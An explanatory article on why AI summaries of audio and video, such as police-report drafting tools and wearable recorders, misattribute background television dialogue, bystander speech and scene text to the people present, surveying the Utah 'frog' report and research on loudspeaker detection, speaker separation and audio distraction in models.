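# Separating primary evidence from background content in AI summaries of audio and video

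## What a recording contains and what happened in front of it

Software built on large language models now turns audio and video recordings into written summaries. Police officers use it to draft reports from body-camera footage, and doctors use it to draft visit notes. Wearable recorders and home cameras come with apps that summarize the day. But a microphone or camera in an ordinary room also picks up things its owner doesn't care about, such as a television in the corner, a stranger's phone call, or a notice on the wall. The summary sometimes presents this background as something that happened to the people present.

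The best-known case is a Utah police report, made public in late 2025, that included a claim that an officer had turned into a frog. Police there said the software had included content from a film playing near the officer's body camera in its narrative of the call. Accounts conflict on where this happened, which film was playing and which product was used.

The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports the story as Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, told it to the city council in late October. Sever had heard it from a son-in-law in the police department of West Jordan, another Utah city. The department had recently adopted report-writing software. As Sever recalled the software's report, the officer became a frog and "a magic book appeared and began granting wishes". In his version, these details got into the report because somebody had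 "Harry Potter" on in the background.

*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, published by the local television station FOX 13 on 19 December 2025, gives a different version. In it, the officer described as changing shape is from Heber City, the report dates from earlier that month, and a Heber City sergeant named Keel identifies the film as "The Princess and the Frog".

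Heber City's trial of report-writing software began around the start of November, after the chief had spoken to the council. So either two departments had nearly the same mishap within a few months, or the town and the film changed as one story was retold. The frog fits the Disney film, in which people turn into frogs, better than it fits Harry Potter, and a chief repeating a relative's anecdote could easily have misremembered the title. This is a guess, since none of these accounts reproduces the report.

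It is also unclear which product wrote the line. Heber City was trying out two, Draft One, from the body-camera and Taser manufacturer Axon, and Code Four, from a startup of the same name, and FOX 13's text does not identify which was responsible. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* names Draft One but gives no source for it. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental body's AI incident monitor, also names Draft One, while Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* names no tool. If it was Draft One, there may be no original to consult, because Axon does not keep the first draft, as the digital-rights group EFF has pointed out. The episode did not deter Heber City, and in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever praised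 the AI-written reports as better than what officers had been writing before.

### Two questions about one sentence

The accounts differ on the town and the film, but they agree on how the error came about. A reader can ask of any sentence in such a report whether its content was in the recording and whether it happened in the scene. Talk of frogs was in the recording because a film was playing within range of the microphone, but no officer turned into a frog. If the police are right that the microphone worked and the software picked up the dialogue well enough, the mistake lies in how the system interpreted words it had transcribed correctly.

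This mistake is slightly odder than copying, because the sentence attributes an event from the film to a Utah police officer who was at the scene. The officer and the event are both in the recording, but the event didn't happen to the officer at the scene or in the film. The same kind of mistake appears in other cases below, where the event is usually attributed to the device's owner.

A summary can also be faithful to its recording but give a poor account of the day, because some events leave no trace in the recording. Victoria Song's *Bee review* for The Verge (2025) describes a month with Bee, a wristband that listens to its wearer's conversations, transcribes them and summarizes the day. Song's own diary for one day included an office tasting of marmalade sandwiches and a delicate exchange of text messages with a friend. Bee's summary omitted both because nobody had spoken about them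 aloud.

### Primary evidence and ambient content

Primary evidence is the part of a recording that bears directly on the question the summary must answer, such as what the people involved said and did. Ambient content is everything else in the recording. When an officer visits a house after a burglary, the conversation with the householder is normally primary evidence, and the film playing on the television is ambient content. Most ambient content that causes trouble is embedded media, bystander speech or scene text.

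Embedded media means a recording or picture inside the recorded scene, such as a television programme, a song, a poster or a phone screen. Song's review has many examples. After she watched an episode of the school sitcom "Abbott Elementary", Bee's to-do list included following news of a Philadelphia transit strike because it would affect her students' journeys. Song is a journalist in the New York area and has no students. Bee also turned the Kendrick Lamar track "tv off" into an acquaintance named Kendra Montesha, who liked mustard and turning televisions off. Users of a rival wearable from Limitless had the same problem. Under *Hide or Remove TV/Music* on the company's feedback board, one user complained that a question about the day brought back what television characters had said or done, and had resorted to going through the logs and tagging the media by hand.

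Bystander speech is talk from people who are near the microphone but have no part in the matter. One of Bee's write-ups described Song discussing a patient of hers in Louisiana who was harming another person, and the to-do list marked the patient for an urgent check. Song had been on a New Jersey bus at about that time and thinks another passenger may have been talking about a patient. This error is harder to spot than the claim that an officer became a frog, because anyone who does not know what Song does for a living could believe she had a troubled patient in Louisiana.

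Scene text is writing physically present in the camera's view, on signs, labels or clothing. It can be wrong about what is happening in the scene. Someone wearing a "SECURITY" jacket may not be a guard, and a shop may be open even though its sign says "Closed", because the owner forgot to turn it round. Somebody may even hang up a sign to mislead the software. Overlay text consists of captions and banners that an editor adds to the frames after filming.

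To sort such material correctly, a system has to work out the source role of each sound or image, meaning where it came from in the scene: participant, bystander, playback, sign or unknown. Some sources need the "unknown" label. Song could only guess about the passenger on the bus, and a summary that left the speaker unidentified would have been more accurate than one that identified the speaker as Song.

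### Why the question decides

Whether a sound or image is background depends on the question the recording is used to answer. If two neighbours disagree about when a fight began, a live news broadcast audible behind the first shout can fix the time, perhaps to the minute, if the broadcast really was live. If the police came about a noise complaint instead, the sound of the television is the primary evidence. A shop sign over a suspect's shoulder can establish the street, and a shout from someone in the next room who never comes into view may be the most important thing on the recording.

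The question can also arise after the recording is over. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) describes being charged by a hotel for a bar drink he had not ordered. His Bee had been running, and its summary of his chat with the bartender supported his memory. The chat was trivial that evening but became the key evidence once the bill was in dispute. Siegler had only a summary, not a recording, and he doubted that it would count for much in court.

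Simply deleting everything a system classes as background is a poor remedy, because someone may later ask a question that only the deleted material could answer. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a service that decides in advance which sounds to describe. The service turns home-camera clips into short descriptions and the day's events into an overview. Its sound descriptions cover only a fixed list of non-verbal sounds, including a doorbell, a barking dog, breaking glass, screaming and a gunshot. This probably keeps film dialogue out of the descriptions, but it probably also excludes a spoken threat from the hallway. Because the list classifies sounds by kind and not by source, it offers no obvious way to tell a real gunshot from one on television.

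Keeping the background content and labelling its origin loses less information than removing it. Bee has managed this at least once. In TechCrunch's *I tried Amazon’s Bee wearable and am both intrigued and slightly creeped* (2026), the reviewer wore a later version of the wristband while watching "Reservoir Dogs" with friends. The reviewer half expected the violence to set off an alarm, but Bee titled the summary "Tarantino Film Scene Analysis". That is a clear improvement on Song's experience a year earlier, though it may have been an easy case, because the film is famous and the friends may well have talked about it as a film. A system would have much less to go on if it recorded an officer asking questions in a stranger's living room over a half-heard programme.

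### From sensor to summary

Turning a scene into a written summary takes a few steps, and a source's role can be lost at each of them. A microphone records all the sound that reaches it as one mixture, so the voices of the officer and the householder may overlap with the television. A camera records a series of frames. Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into timestamped words, and diarisation divides the speech by voice and labels who spoke when. The system typically selects only some of the video frames, because a long recording contains too many to process. A language model receives some or all of this material, along with an instruction such as "write a police report", and produces the summary.

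A cascaded system first makes a transcript, then gives the text to a language model. Draft One works this way, according to the Denver newspaper Westword (2025). It passes transcribed body-camera audio to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which writes the draft. In a demonstration that The Park Record watched, the draft contained many prompts for the officer to fill in details that a transcript cannot supply, such as what a suspect looked like. But a draft can include a wide range of recorded sound. The Associated Press (2024) described one that drew on all the sounds and radio chatter picked up by an Oklahoma City sergeant's microphone while he and his dog searched for a group of suspects for nearly an hour.

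An audio-language model takes in sound without a separate transcript and answers in text or speech. In principle, it has clues that a transcript lacks, such as the thin sound of a small loudspeaker, the music under a line of dialogue, and the difference between a nearby voice and one across the room. A vision-language model takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. It can detect that a television is on, which might explain the dialogue. It also receives every sign, label and screen in the frame. Code Four uses body-camera video as well as audio. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Axon had also experimented with computer vision and found that it was not ready.

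A cascaded design offers the simplest explanation for the frog error, though this is a reconstruction, since none of the accounts includes the transcript. An officer asks a question, a resident answers, and a character in the film exclaims about having become a frog. A person listening to the recording would hear at once that the third voice comes from a television, but a bare transcript shows only three lines of text. If diarisation gives the film character the same kind of speaker label as everyone else, the character appears to be part of the conversation. If it merges the character's voice with the officer's, the transcript attributes the exclamation to the officer. The language model then has to write a police narrative from these lines, and because the main figure in such a narrative is usually the officer, it could say that the officer became a frog.

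### Borrowed content and invented content

The frog was closely related to the television audio, though not to anything that happened in the house. News coverage still tended to call it a hallucination, a common word for language model output that has no basis in the input. Techdirt uses the term in its headline, and the OECD entry describes the software as "hallucinating content unrelated to reality".

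Android Authority collected complaints from users of Google Home. One man said the system had given him a name he had never entered, although the actions it described were his own. Another user said it had reported that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room. He does have a friend called David, but David had not visited, and nobody had vacuumed. If these users are right, the footage contains no vacuuming, whereas the Utah recording does contain the film.

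The difference between invented content and recorded background dialogue affects which remedies can work. An Axon spokesperson told Westword that the company had calibrated its model to remove creativity and embellishment. That is a sensible precaution against invention, but it does little about a film playing in the background, because the film's dialogue is still in the model's input. Checking the draft against the transcript has the same weakness. It would flag the vacuuming, which matches nothing in the input, but might well miss the frog, because the transcript does contain one. Better speech recognition could even make the problem worse by transcribing the television's dialogue more completely.

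The cause of a real error is not always so clear. Bee recorded as facts about Song that she had found the film "Only Lovers Left Alive" only moderately enjoyable and that she dislikes German sausages. She loves the film and recalls no such conversation. She believed she had mentioned disliking the sausages only at a gathering where she had muted the device. Either entry could have come from a stranger's opinion, a forgotten remark, a failed mute button or invention. Bee kept transcripts but no audio, so Song could search for the words but could not listen to check who had said them.

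## How background speech enters a transcript

Like Song, the language model in a cascaded system has a transcript but no sound to check it against. Each earlier stage passes on less information about where a sound came from than the microphone picked up, and the model receives only a list of words with times and speaker numbers.

### From sound to labelled text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a single waveform, so a recorder with one microphone doesn't capture which direction a sound came from. Two or more microphones capture some of this information, because a sound from the left reaches the left microphone slightly earlier and louder. Software often discards it later. *SEA-LM* (2026), a paper on smart glasses from the University of Maryland and Google, notes that audio-language models have mostly worked from a single channel, which loses the differences between microphones.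 A single channel still carries loudness, echo and the tone of a small loudspeaker.

Speech detection software then marks the stretches of the waveform that contain speech, which saves computing and keeps the next stage from turning traffic noise into words. It also marks speech from a television, and may even remove the best clues to where that speech came from. A theme tune or a squeal of tyres would tell a human listener that a film was on, but the software discards both because neither is speech.

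Cruder switches have the same weakness. The Bee Frontier, a wristband Amazon released in October 2026, can turn off its microphone after a set interval without audio, such as 10 or 15 minutes (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). A television left on nearby would presumably keep the microphone on.

The speech recognizer converts the marked stretches of audio into words with timestamps. The text doesn't record loudness, echo or tone of voice, so words muttered across the room look the same as words from a loudspeaker. Television speech is not necessarily hard to transcribe, since actors tend to speak clearly and sound engineers mix dialogue so that viewers can follow it. The recognizer may therefore transcribe a film playing near the microphone more accurately than the answers of a resident standing in the kitchen.

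Diarisation also works from the audio. A typical program converts each stretch into a list of numbers that describes the voice, groups similar lists, and gives each group a label such as "Speaker 3". The label means only that the software found these stretches similar. Actors in a film playing in the background get labels too, so a film with six speaking parts can add six speakers to the transcript of a recording made in a room with two people.

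The grouping also goes wrong with live speakers. Song's review says that at a dinner, Bee had trouble distinguishing between her, her friend and the waiter. She tried labelling the speakers by hand but soon tired of it. Bee also produced a summary that turned the Kendrick Lamar lyric into Song telling someone called Mustard to turn off the television, then mentioned leftover charcuterie. The charcuterie sounds like real household talk. If it was, Bee combined the lyric and a conversation in one sentence and attributed both to Song.

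### What body-camera sound does to a transcript

*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascaded system for body-camera footage from the police department of Rochester, New York. The footage was 1,225 videos, about 1,877 hours, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The system cut the sound into 30-second pieces and used a separation model, SepReformer, to split overlapping voices into one track per speaker. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, transcribed the tracks, and the language model Llama 3.3 summarized the merged text. The team had started with 15-second pieces, but these broke up conversations and made speakers harder to follow. Longer pieces kept conversations together but needed more computing and made the voices harder to separate.

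Whisper transcribed routine traffic stops well. In chaotic scenes it repeated phrases and missed key details, and the system mislabeled speakers. The officer's voice was usually clearer than the civilians', probably because the camera sits on the officer's chest. SepReformer handled two speakers but performed poorly when three or more overlapped. In long recordings, such as those over 30 minutes, the system began to confuse or swap speakers, and the average video in the collection ran about an hour and a half. A television makes these problems worse, because an officer interviewing one resident while a film plays is already in a scene with three or more voices.

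Srbinovska and colleagues also compared two versions of Whisper, "base" and "small", on 20 transcripts. The base version averaged 458.5 repeated lines per transcript and the small version 549. Between 

the two versions, 34.3% or 39.6% of the words in one transcript were missing from the other, depending on the direction of the comparison. They took the longer base transcripts to be more complete and switched to that version, with people checking and correcting the text.

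That reading is doubtful because "small" is, despite its name, the larger of the two models, and without a human transcript, the extra words from "base" could be real speech or filler that nobody said. The comparison does show that transcripts of the same footage from two versions of one recognizer differed in a third or more of their words. Both models are modest by current standards, so a newer recognizer would probably do better. The team did not measure how much television speech got into the transcripts. The background noise it describes is mostly sirens, vehicles and people talking over each other.

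The system's noise reduction made speech clearer, but too much of it removed subtle features of the voice. The same filtering could plausibly remove the echo or hum that marks a voice as coming from a television. The system also aligned the text with the separated tracks to label each speaker as a police officer or a civilian, so a film character heard in the background would get one of those labels unless a human checker noticed.

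### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

Several properties of a sound that are lost in transcription could reveal its source: its loudness, direction and reverberation, distortion from a loudspeaker, the rhythm of turn-taking, and the known voice of the person wearing the device. Researchers have tested most of these, some with very good results, but none of the four studies below tested its method on a television programme.

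The oldest of them, *Discriminate Natural Versus Loudspeaker Emitted Speech* (Le, Gilberton and Duong, 2019), comes closest. Home speakers such as Amazon's Echo were responding to radios and televisions at the time, and the paper tests ways to tell live voices from played ones. Ten people each read a paragraph in English and another in French, in two small rooms, at one and three metres from two different microphones. The researchers removed noise from the recordings, played them through three loudspeakers, two of which came from a TV set, and recorded the playback. They then added clips from ASVspoof 2017, a public collection of genuine and replayed speech, and cut everything into one-second pieces. Their best classifier, a small neural network that used features from two existing sound-recognition networks, labelled 90.43% of the test clips correctly.

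The accuracy figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. About 73% of the test clips were loudspeaker speech, so a program that always answered "loudspeaker" would have scored 72.63%, exactly the same as the older baseline system. At 90% accuracy, a classifier would mislabel around 340 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, although averaging over a longer stretch should remove many of those errors.

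The played clips were also unlike television. They were readings, whereas a film has actors, music and effects and is recorded somewhere other than the viewer's living room. Each clip had passed through a microphone, a noise filter and a loudspeaker before the final recording, so the classifier could have learned traces of the filter or the first microphone as well as the sound of the loudspeaker. The researchers put each loudspeaker where the reader had been, which stopped the classifier from relying on position or room echo. This was good practice, but it left reverberation untested as a cue. A real programme carries echo from both the place where it was filmed and the room where it is playing, so it might be easier to detect than these clips.

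Later work used several microphones. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ArrayID, a system first presented in 2022 that protects smart speakers from attackers who replay a recording of the owner's voice. Smart speakers often have six or more microphones in a ring. In the paper's model, a microphone at distance d from the source records the emitted sound s multiplied by C·e^(−αd), where C is a constant and α describes how strongly the air absorbs the sound. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Taking the standard deviation across the microphones then removes the terms they share and leaves ασ, where σ is the standard deviation of their distances from the source. The model assumes that α depends on the emitted sound, so the result should differ between a mouth and a loudspeaker, provided that σ stays the same when the source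 moves.

In a simulation of a ring of microphones with a radius of five centimetres and a source one to three metres away, σ was 3.38 centimetres with six microphones and varied by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. With two microphones, σ ranged from zero to 7.07 centimetres depending on the angle of the source.

The researchers recorded 20 people giving voice commands such as "OK Google" and replayed the commands through 14 devices, producing 32,780 clips in total. ArrayID combined the measure above with other features of the sound and correctly classified 99.84% of the clips as live or replayed. It accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed clips as live and rejected 40 of 10,241 live ones. A rival method that needs only one microphone did nearly as well on these indoor recordings, at 98.81%. On an outside dataset that included recordings made outdoors and in vehicles, ArrayID's accuracy was 97.78%,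 while the single-microphone method's fell to 84.37%.

A body camera or wristband has more in common with the outdoor and vehicle recordings, since it moves and rarely carries a ring of six microphones. ArrayID's near-perfect score also comes from splitting one pool of people and devices into halves for training and testing, so it is weak evidence of how well ArrayID would handle an unfamiliar television. The test used short replayed commands, whereas a broadcast can run for hours with many voices.

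Even a perfect loudspeaker detector would not pick out the primary evidence, because some of what comes through a loudspeaker may belong in the report. Examples include a dispatcher on a police radio, a relative on speakerphone, and a threatening voicemail that a victim plays to an officer. The passenger on Song's bus, if there was one, was speaking live but had nothing to do with her. A system therefore also has to identify who is talking with whom.

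### Finding the wearer's own conversation

The wearer's own voice is usually the easiest to identify because it is the closest to the microphone and normally the loudest. Loudness is much less useful for identifying anyone else, since a loud television can drown out a resident on the sofa.

*Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (Hu, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a hearing aid for crowded rooms that uses the wearer's voice to find the people they are talking with. The system first isolates the wearer's speech, using microphones at both ears. Once a second, a slower model compares that speech with the full mixture to identify the pattern of turns, since people in one conversation mostly alternate and leave short gaps. A fast model, running every 12.5 milliseconds, uses this pattern to let the wearer's conversation partners through and suppress other talkers.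 The system needs no list of names or voices. Trained on English speech, it also improved the partners' voices in Mandarin and Japanese recordings, which suggests that it relies more on timing than on words.

For a realistic test, 11 people recorded 6.8 hours of conversation through microphones worn at their ears. The researchers mixed each conversation with another that a silent listener had recorded nearby. The system picked out the right voice in 85.0% of turns when the wearer was talking with one partner, and in 73.4% when there were two. It boosted an outsider instead in 1.1% and 3.7% of turns, respectively. In most of the remaining turns, it boosted neither a partner nor an outsider. Its accuracy with one partner was well below the 99.2% it had reached on artificial two-person conversations.

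The timing cue is sometimes unreliable in ways that matter for summaries. When the two conversations changed speaker within a second of each other, as happened in 11.3% of turns, the partner's voice improved by about 5 decibels, compared with around 8 otherwise. In one recording, the wearer said nothing for more than two minutes, and the system lost the partner until the wearer spoke again. A police officer who lets a witness talk without interrupting would create the same kind of silence, possibly during the most important part of the statement.

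In the paper, the interfering speech was always live conversation. Film characters respond to each other and not to the viewer, so turn-taking should in principle exclude them well whenever the wearer is talking with someone in the room. When the wearer is watching alone, the system has no exchange of turns with the wearer to use, and the paper explicitly excludes passive listening from its aims.

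### Direction, and the missing label for playback

Smart glasses can have enough microphones to detect the direction of a voice, and *SEA-LM* uses this in a model that takes in sound directly. The researchers added a second audio input, which carries direction, to an existing language model, Google's Gemma 4. In one task, which the researchers call role-aware transcription, the model transcribes all the speech, labels each speaker as the wearer or a bystander, and gives times for everyone and locations for the bystanders. For comparison, they trained the same language model on the same scenes with one audio channel and no directional input.

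| Measure | One channel | *SEA-LM* |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in horizontal direction | 87.5° | 14.9° |
| Role-aware transcription: outputs with an invented outside source | 15.6% | 4.5% |
| Role-aware transcription: outputs with a missed outside source | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Role-aware transcription: word errors | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Word errors when transcribing only the wearer | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Word errors when transcribing only a bystander in a given direction | 38.1% | 32.5% |

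Random guessing would give an average direction error of 90 degrees, so the single-channel model had learned almost nothing about direction. It still detected perfectly whether the wearer was speaking. So in these scenes the extra microphones mainly helped with people other than the wearer, by making the model much less likely to report a source that was not there. Even when given a direction to listen in, the model got nearly a third of bystanders' words wrong.

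The researchers did all of this in a computer simulation. They modelled two designs of glasses in box-shaped rooms, chose 1,211 arrangements of four to nine microphones, and built 30-second scenes from audiobook readings and sound effects. Neither the wearer nor the sources moved. *SEA-LM* also classifies each sound as the wearer's speech, a bystander's speech or something other than speech. It has no category for playback, so it would presumably treat a newsreader's voice from a loudspeaker as a bystander speaking from that spot.

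The location could still be useful to a later stage. A television stays in one place, so software that kept the directions could mark a group of different voices coming from the same point as probable playback, though it would have to correct for the wearer's head movements. The paper does not attempt this. A summary of a visit to someone's living room needs both the paper's labels, which separate the wearer from bystanders, and those of Le and colleagues, which separate live speech from loudspeaker playback.

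### What has changed in Bee

Bee's makers knew early on that the device could mistake broadcasts for conversations. Maria de Lourdes Zollo, the co-founder and chief executive, told Song they were working on "liveness detection", an update to prevent this. In the meantime, Song wore headphones or muted the device when she watched television. Headphones work well because they keep the sound from reaching the microphone, and a police officer can get a similar result by asking the householder to turn off the television. Muting works only if the user remembers to do it and the device responds. Song believed she had disconnected Bee before handing it to a photographer, but later found transcripts of a private conversation the photographer had while holding it. A method that assumes the nearest voice is the owner's would have attributed the photographer's words to Song.

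Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025. Fortune's *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (2025) reports that Amazon did not disclose the price. Bee has since gained several features. Amazon highlights Voice Notes, which captures thoughts spoken aloud. Engadget's *Bee has been busy since its acquisition by Amazon last year* describes Actions, which connects Bee to the owner's email and calendar and tries to turn spoken commitments into tasks. Actions makes source errors more serious. When Bee mistook a school sitcom for Song's life, it added a silly item to a to-do list. Now a television character's promise could, at least in principle, lead to a draft email or a calendar entry.

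The new hardware of October 2026 is the Frontier wristband and the Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone. Rao mentions the Frontier's two microphones, their control button and a light that shows when they are on, but no feature for recognizing broadcasts, so it is unclear whether the promised update ever shipped. Two microphones can give some information about a sound's direction, but in ArrayID's simulation they were too few for a stable loudspeaker test, even on a stationary tabletop device.

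Bee now learns its owner's voice. Siegler describes a short set-up step for this, after which the device identified his family members by name, though he had not entered their voices. He found the summaries very good, though perhaps not completely accurate. Recognizing the owner's voice should prevent errors like the Louisiana patient, in which Bee appears to have attributed a stranger's words to Song. It does not distinguish a television from other people nearby, since none of those voices are the owner's. Software that learns household members from the voices it picks up every day could even label a nightly newsreader as a relative, although Siegler reports nothing like that.

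According to Rao, Bee's new devices process audio in real time and then delete it. This protects the privacy of people nearby, but it also removes information about loudness, echo and direction that could help identify a voice as playback. The software therefore has to mark playback before the audio is deleted, because no later stage can check the recording.

### Nine sounds and no speech

Google's home cameras avoid most of these problems because their sound descriptions leave out speech. The descriptions can still include sound effects from a film, since all nine sounds on Google's list, including footsteps and gunshots, occur in films.

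The cameras also capture and describe sound only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has started a recorded event. This filter should keep out a film playing to an empty, motionless room. But if a cat walked past during a gunfight in the film, it would start an event, and the owner could get a notification about a gunshot at home. A real gunshot in the next room would go undescribed if nothing moved in front of the camera, because no event would start.

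## How irrelevant sound affects models that listen directly

Because an audio-language model works from the sound itself, it could in principle recognize speech from a television and leave it out of a police report. But in tests so far, unrelated sound changes models' answers even to written questions, and models often rely on the words spoken when the sound points to a different answer.

### From sound to tokens

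A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are usually short pieces of text. An audio-language model also turns sound into tokens and puts them in the same sequence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model of that name, describes a simple design in which software replaces every 25 milliseconds of sound with one of 4,096 codes. A minute of sound becomes 2,400 tokens, which the model processes exactly as it does text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a more compact design that uses one token for every 160 milliseconds, or 375 a minute, and inserts written timestamps among them.

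Apertus loses some clues about where a sound came from because it takes in a single channel, which carries no direction, and adjusts every recording to the same peak volume. Echo and tone may survive in the tokens, but neither design adds a label for a sound's source. When a resident talks over a television, the same tokens represent both voices.

To choose each word of its answer, the model combines information from the tokens before it, giving some far more weight than others. In the standard design, these weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so an irrelevant sound can change which answer the model chooses when it scores two almost equally.

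### Changed answers behind a steady score

*Selective Listening* (Sun, Xu and Dou, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave four open models multiple-choice questions answerable from the text alone. They used 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 14,042 questions on many subjects from MMLU. Each model answered every question without audio and again with an unrelated clip, either an environmental recording or five seconds of someone reading aloud. The researchers also screened the speech clips used with MMLU for words that overlapped with the questions. They read the 28 flagged pairs and found no clip that gave away an answer.

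The two main measures are Influence Rate and Answer Flip. Influence Rate is the share of questions on which the model goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the sound is added. Answer Flip is the share on which the answer changes at all, including from one wrong answer to another. If *a* of *N* answers go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, the Influence Rate is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, but accuracy changes by only (*b* − *a*)/*N*. When *a* and *b* are nearly equal, accuracy barely changes, even if both are large.

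On MMLU, adding environmental sound changed 16.06% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers, but its accuracy barely moved, from 67.42% to 67.58%. The Influence Rate was 11.80%, or roughly 840 questions that went from wrong to right and 820 that went from right to wrong. About 600 more changed from one wrong answer to another. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the sound made no difference or helped slightly.

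Across all models and question sets, Answer Flip ranged from 9.04% to 40.51%. Speech changed more answers than environmental sound in all eight comparisons, though usually by only a few percentage points. Voxtral-Mini-3B chooses its words partly at random, so some of its answers would probably have changed on a second run without any sound. The paper's confidence intervals don't cover that randomness. The Qwen models ran without randomness, so their changes are better evidence that sound affects answers.

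The vulnerable questions seem to be those the model was already close to getting wrong. When environmental sound turned a right answer from Qwen2.5-Omni into a wrong one, the right answer had led by only 0.21 in the model's internal scoring before the sound was added. The lead was 3.74 for comparison questions whose answers stayed the same. The audio signal inside the model was about equally strong in both groups.

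### Silence changes answers too

An earlier experiment suggests that much of this effect has little to do with what the sound contains. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested six open models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. They added five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint synthetic noise, or a real-world recording. With silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 79.15%, but its answers to 10.16% of the problems switched between right and wrong. Longer clips and louder noise disrupted answers more, and larger models of the same design were less affected.

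Silence contains no dialogue that a model could include in its summary, so these changes are a different fault from the one that apparently led an AI system to write that an officer had turned into a frog. They show that an audio input can disturb a model's reasoning, but not that a model will report events in a film as real.

A summarizer also always has some audio, so "no sound" is an unrealistic baseline, and comparing one irrelevant sound with another is more useful. When Li and colleagues replaced silence with real-world recordings, 7.9% to 17.4% of answers switched between right and wrong, depending on the model and question set. If summaries behave similarly, two recordings of the same interview could lead to different statements about a doubtful detail because a tap was running during one of them.

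### Turning down the audio

Sun and colleagues looked for where irrelevant sound affects each model. They reduced the output of different parts of the audio-processing network and checked which reductions restored the original answers. In the Qwen models, reducing the output of the 26th of 32 layers worked best. The other two models also had a point near the end of the audio network where this worked.

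Their remedy, ICAP-Gate, multiplies the signal at that point by a number g. If the instruction explicitly asks the model to listen, for instance to transcribe a recording, g is 1 and the signal is unchanged. Otherwise g is 0.25, or 0.10 for Phi-4-MM. The table gives the results on MMLU.

| Model | Added sound | Accuracy without sound | Accuracy with sound | Answer Flip | Answer Flip with ICAP-Gate |
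|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Environmental | 67.42% | 67.58% | 16.06% | 12.60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Speech | 67.42% | 66.00% | 18.89% | 15.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Environmental | 60.36% | 59.76% | 21.61% | 19.40% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 60.36% | 58.97% | 25.17% | 20.65% |
| Phi-4-MM | Environmental | 63.99% | 57.28% | 39.56% | 38.04% |
| Phi-4-MM | Speech | 63.99% | 57.25% | 40.51% | 38.73% |
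| Voxtral-Mini-3B | Environmental | 57.79% | 58.00% | 37.53% | 36.00% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | Speech | 57.79% | 56.62% | 39.52% | 36.28% |

Both measures fell in all 16 combinations of model, question set and sound, but most of the answer changes remained. For Influence Rate, the confidence interval excluded zero in 12 of the 16. Accuracy sometimes fell too. For example, Voxtral's score on ARC-Challenge with environmental sound went from 73.38% to 71.76%. The method adds almost no computing time.

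Telling the model to concentrate on useful information works badly. With speech added to MMLU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed 27.35% of its answers under such a prompt, compared with 18.89% with no remedy. Taking the most common of eight generated answers led to slightly fewer changes than ICAP-Gate, but took seven to nine times as long as generating a single answer. This kind of voting would be hard to apply to summaries, since eight drafts of a police report would all be worded differently. It would also keep a line from a film if the line appeared in most of the drafts.

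### A request to summarize is a request to listen

ICAP-Gate is designed for tasks where the model can ignore the audio, but a model summarizing a recording has to use it. Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, lists summarizing audio among the main uses. An instruction to summarize a recording should set g to 1, which leaves the model as susceptible to a television in the background as it would be without ICAP-Gate.

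The gate looks for cue words in the instruction, so its behavior depends heavily on the wording. Sun and colleagues tested it on 240 deliberately difficult instructions. It recognized all 40 explicit requests to listen but missed all 80 that implied listening or paraphrased the request without a cue word. It also opened for all 40 instructions that said audio wasn't needed. "Write a police report" contains no obvious cue word, so the gate might well turn down the witness's voice along with the television. When the researchers kept the audio turned down during transcription, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's word error rate rose from 17.74% to 98.60%.

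A more sensitive test of the instruction wouldn't solve this, because g applies to the whole sound, and no single value can keep a witness's voice while removing the sound of a television in the same room. The experiments also didn't include conversations or recordings with several speakers.

*Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits a recording into speech and everything else, then uses a language model to decide from the instruction which part to emphasize. In heavy noise, this modestly improved transcription, lowering one model's word error rate from 27.45% to 25.39%. The software could help with a siren in the background of a witness's account, but it would emphasize film dialogue along with the witness's voice because both are speech.

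### Following the words instead of the sound

Without an outside filter, the model itself would have to recognize that a voice sounds like a broadcast. In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this kind of acoustic evidence when the words suggest something else. In their 2,756 clips, the words conflict with the speaker's tone, the background sounds, or the apparent age and sex of the voice. In one type of clip, a sentence about a quiet place plays over traffic noise, and the model must name the place that the background sounds suggest.

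Qwen3-Omni did best on these background clips, with 14.3% correct, and none of the other six models reached 8%. Human listeners got 75.0% of a sample right. The listeners chose from a list while the models answered freely, so the true gap is probably smaller, though unlikely to disappear. Models did much better on age and sex, where three scored between 66% and 73%.

Misleading text in the prompt can cause errors even when a speaker's words and voice agree. On clips where they agreed, SALMONN's score on age and sex dropped from 72.8% to 7.3% when the prompt misdescribed the speaker. A summarizer's standing instructions may have a similar effect. If they describe every recording as an officer interviewing a member of the public, the model may identify a film character as one or the other.

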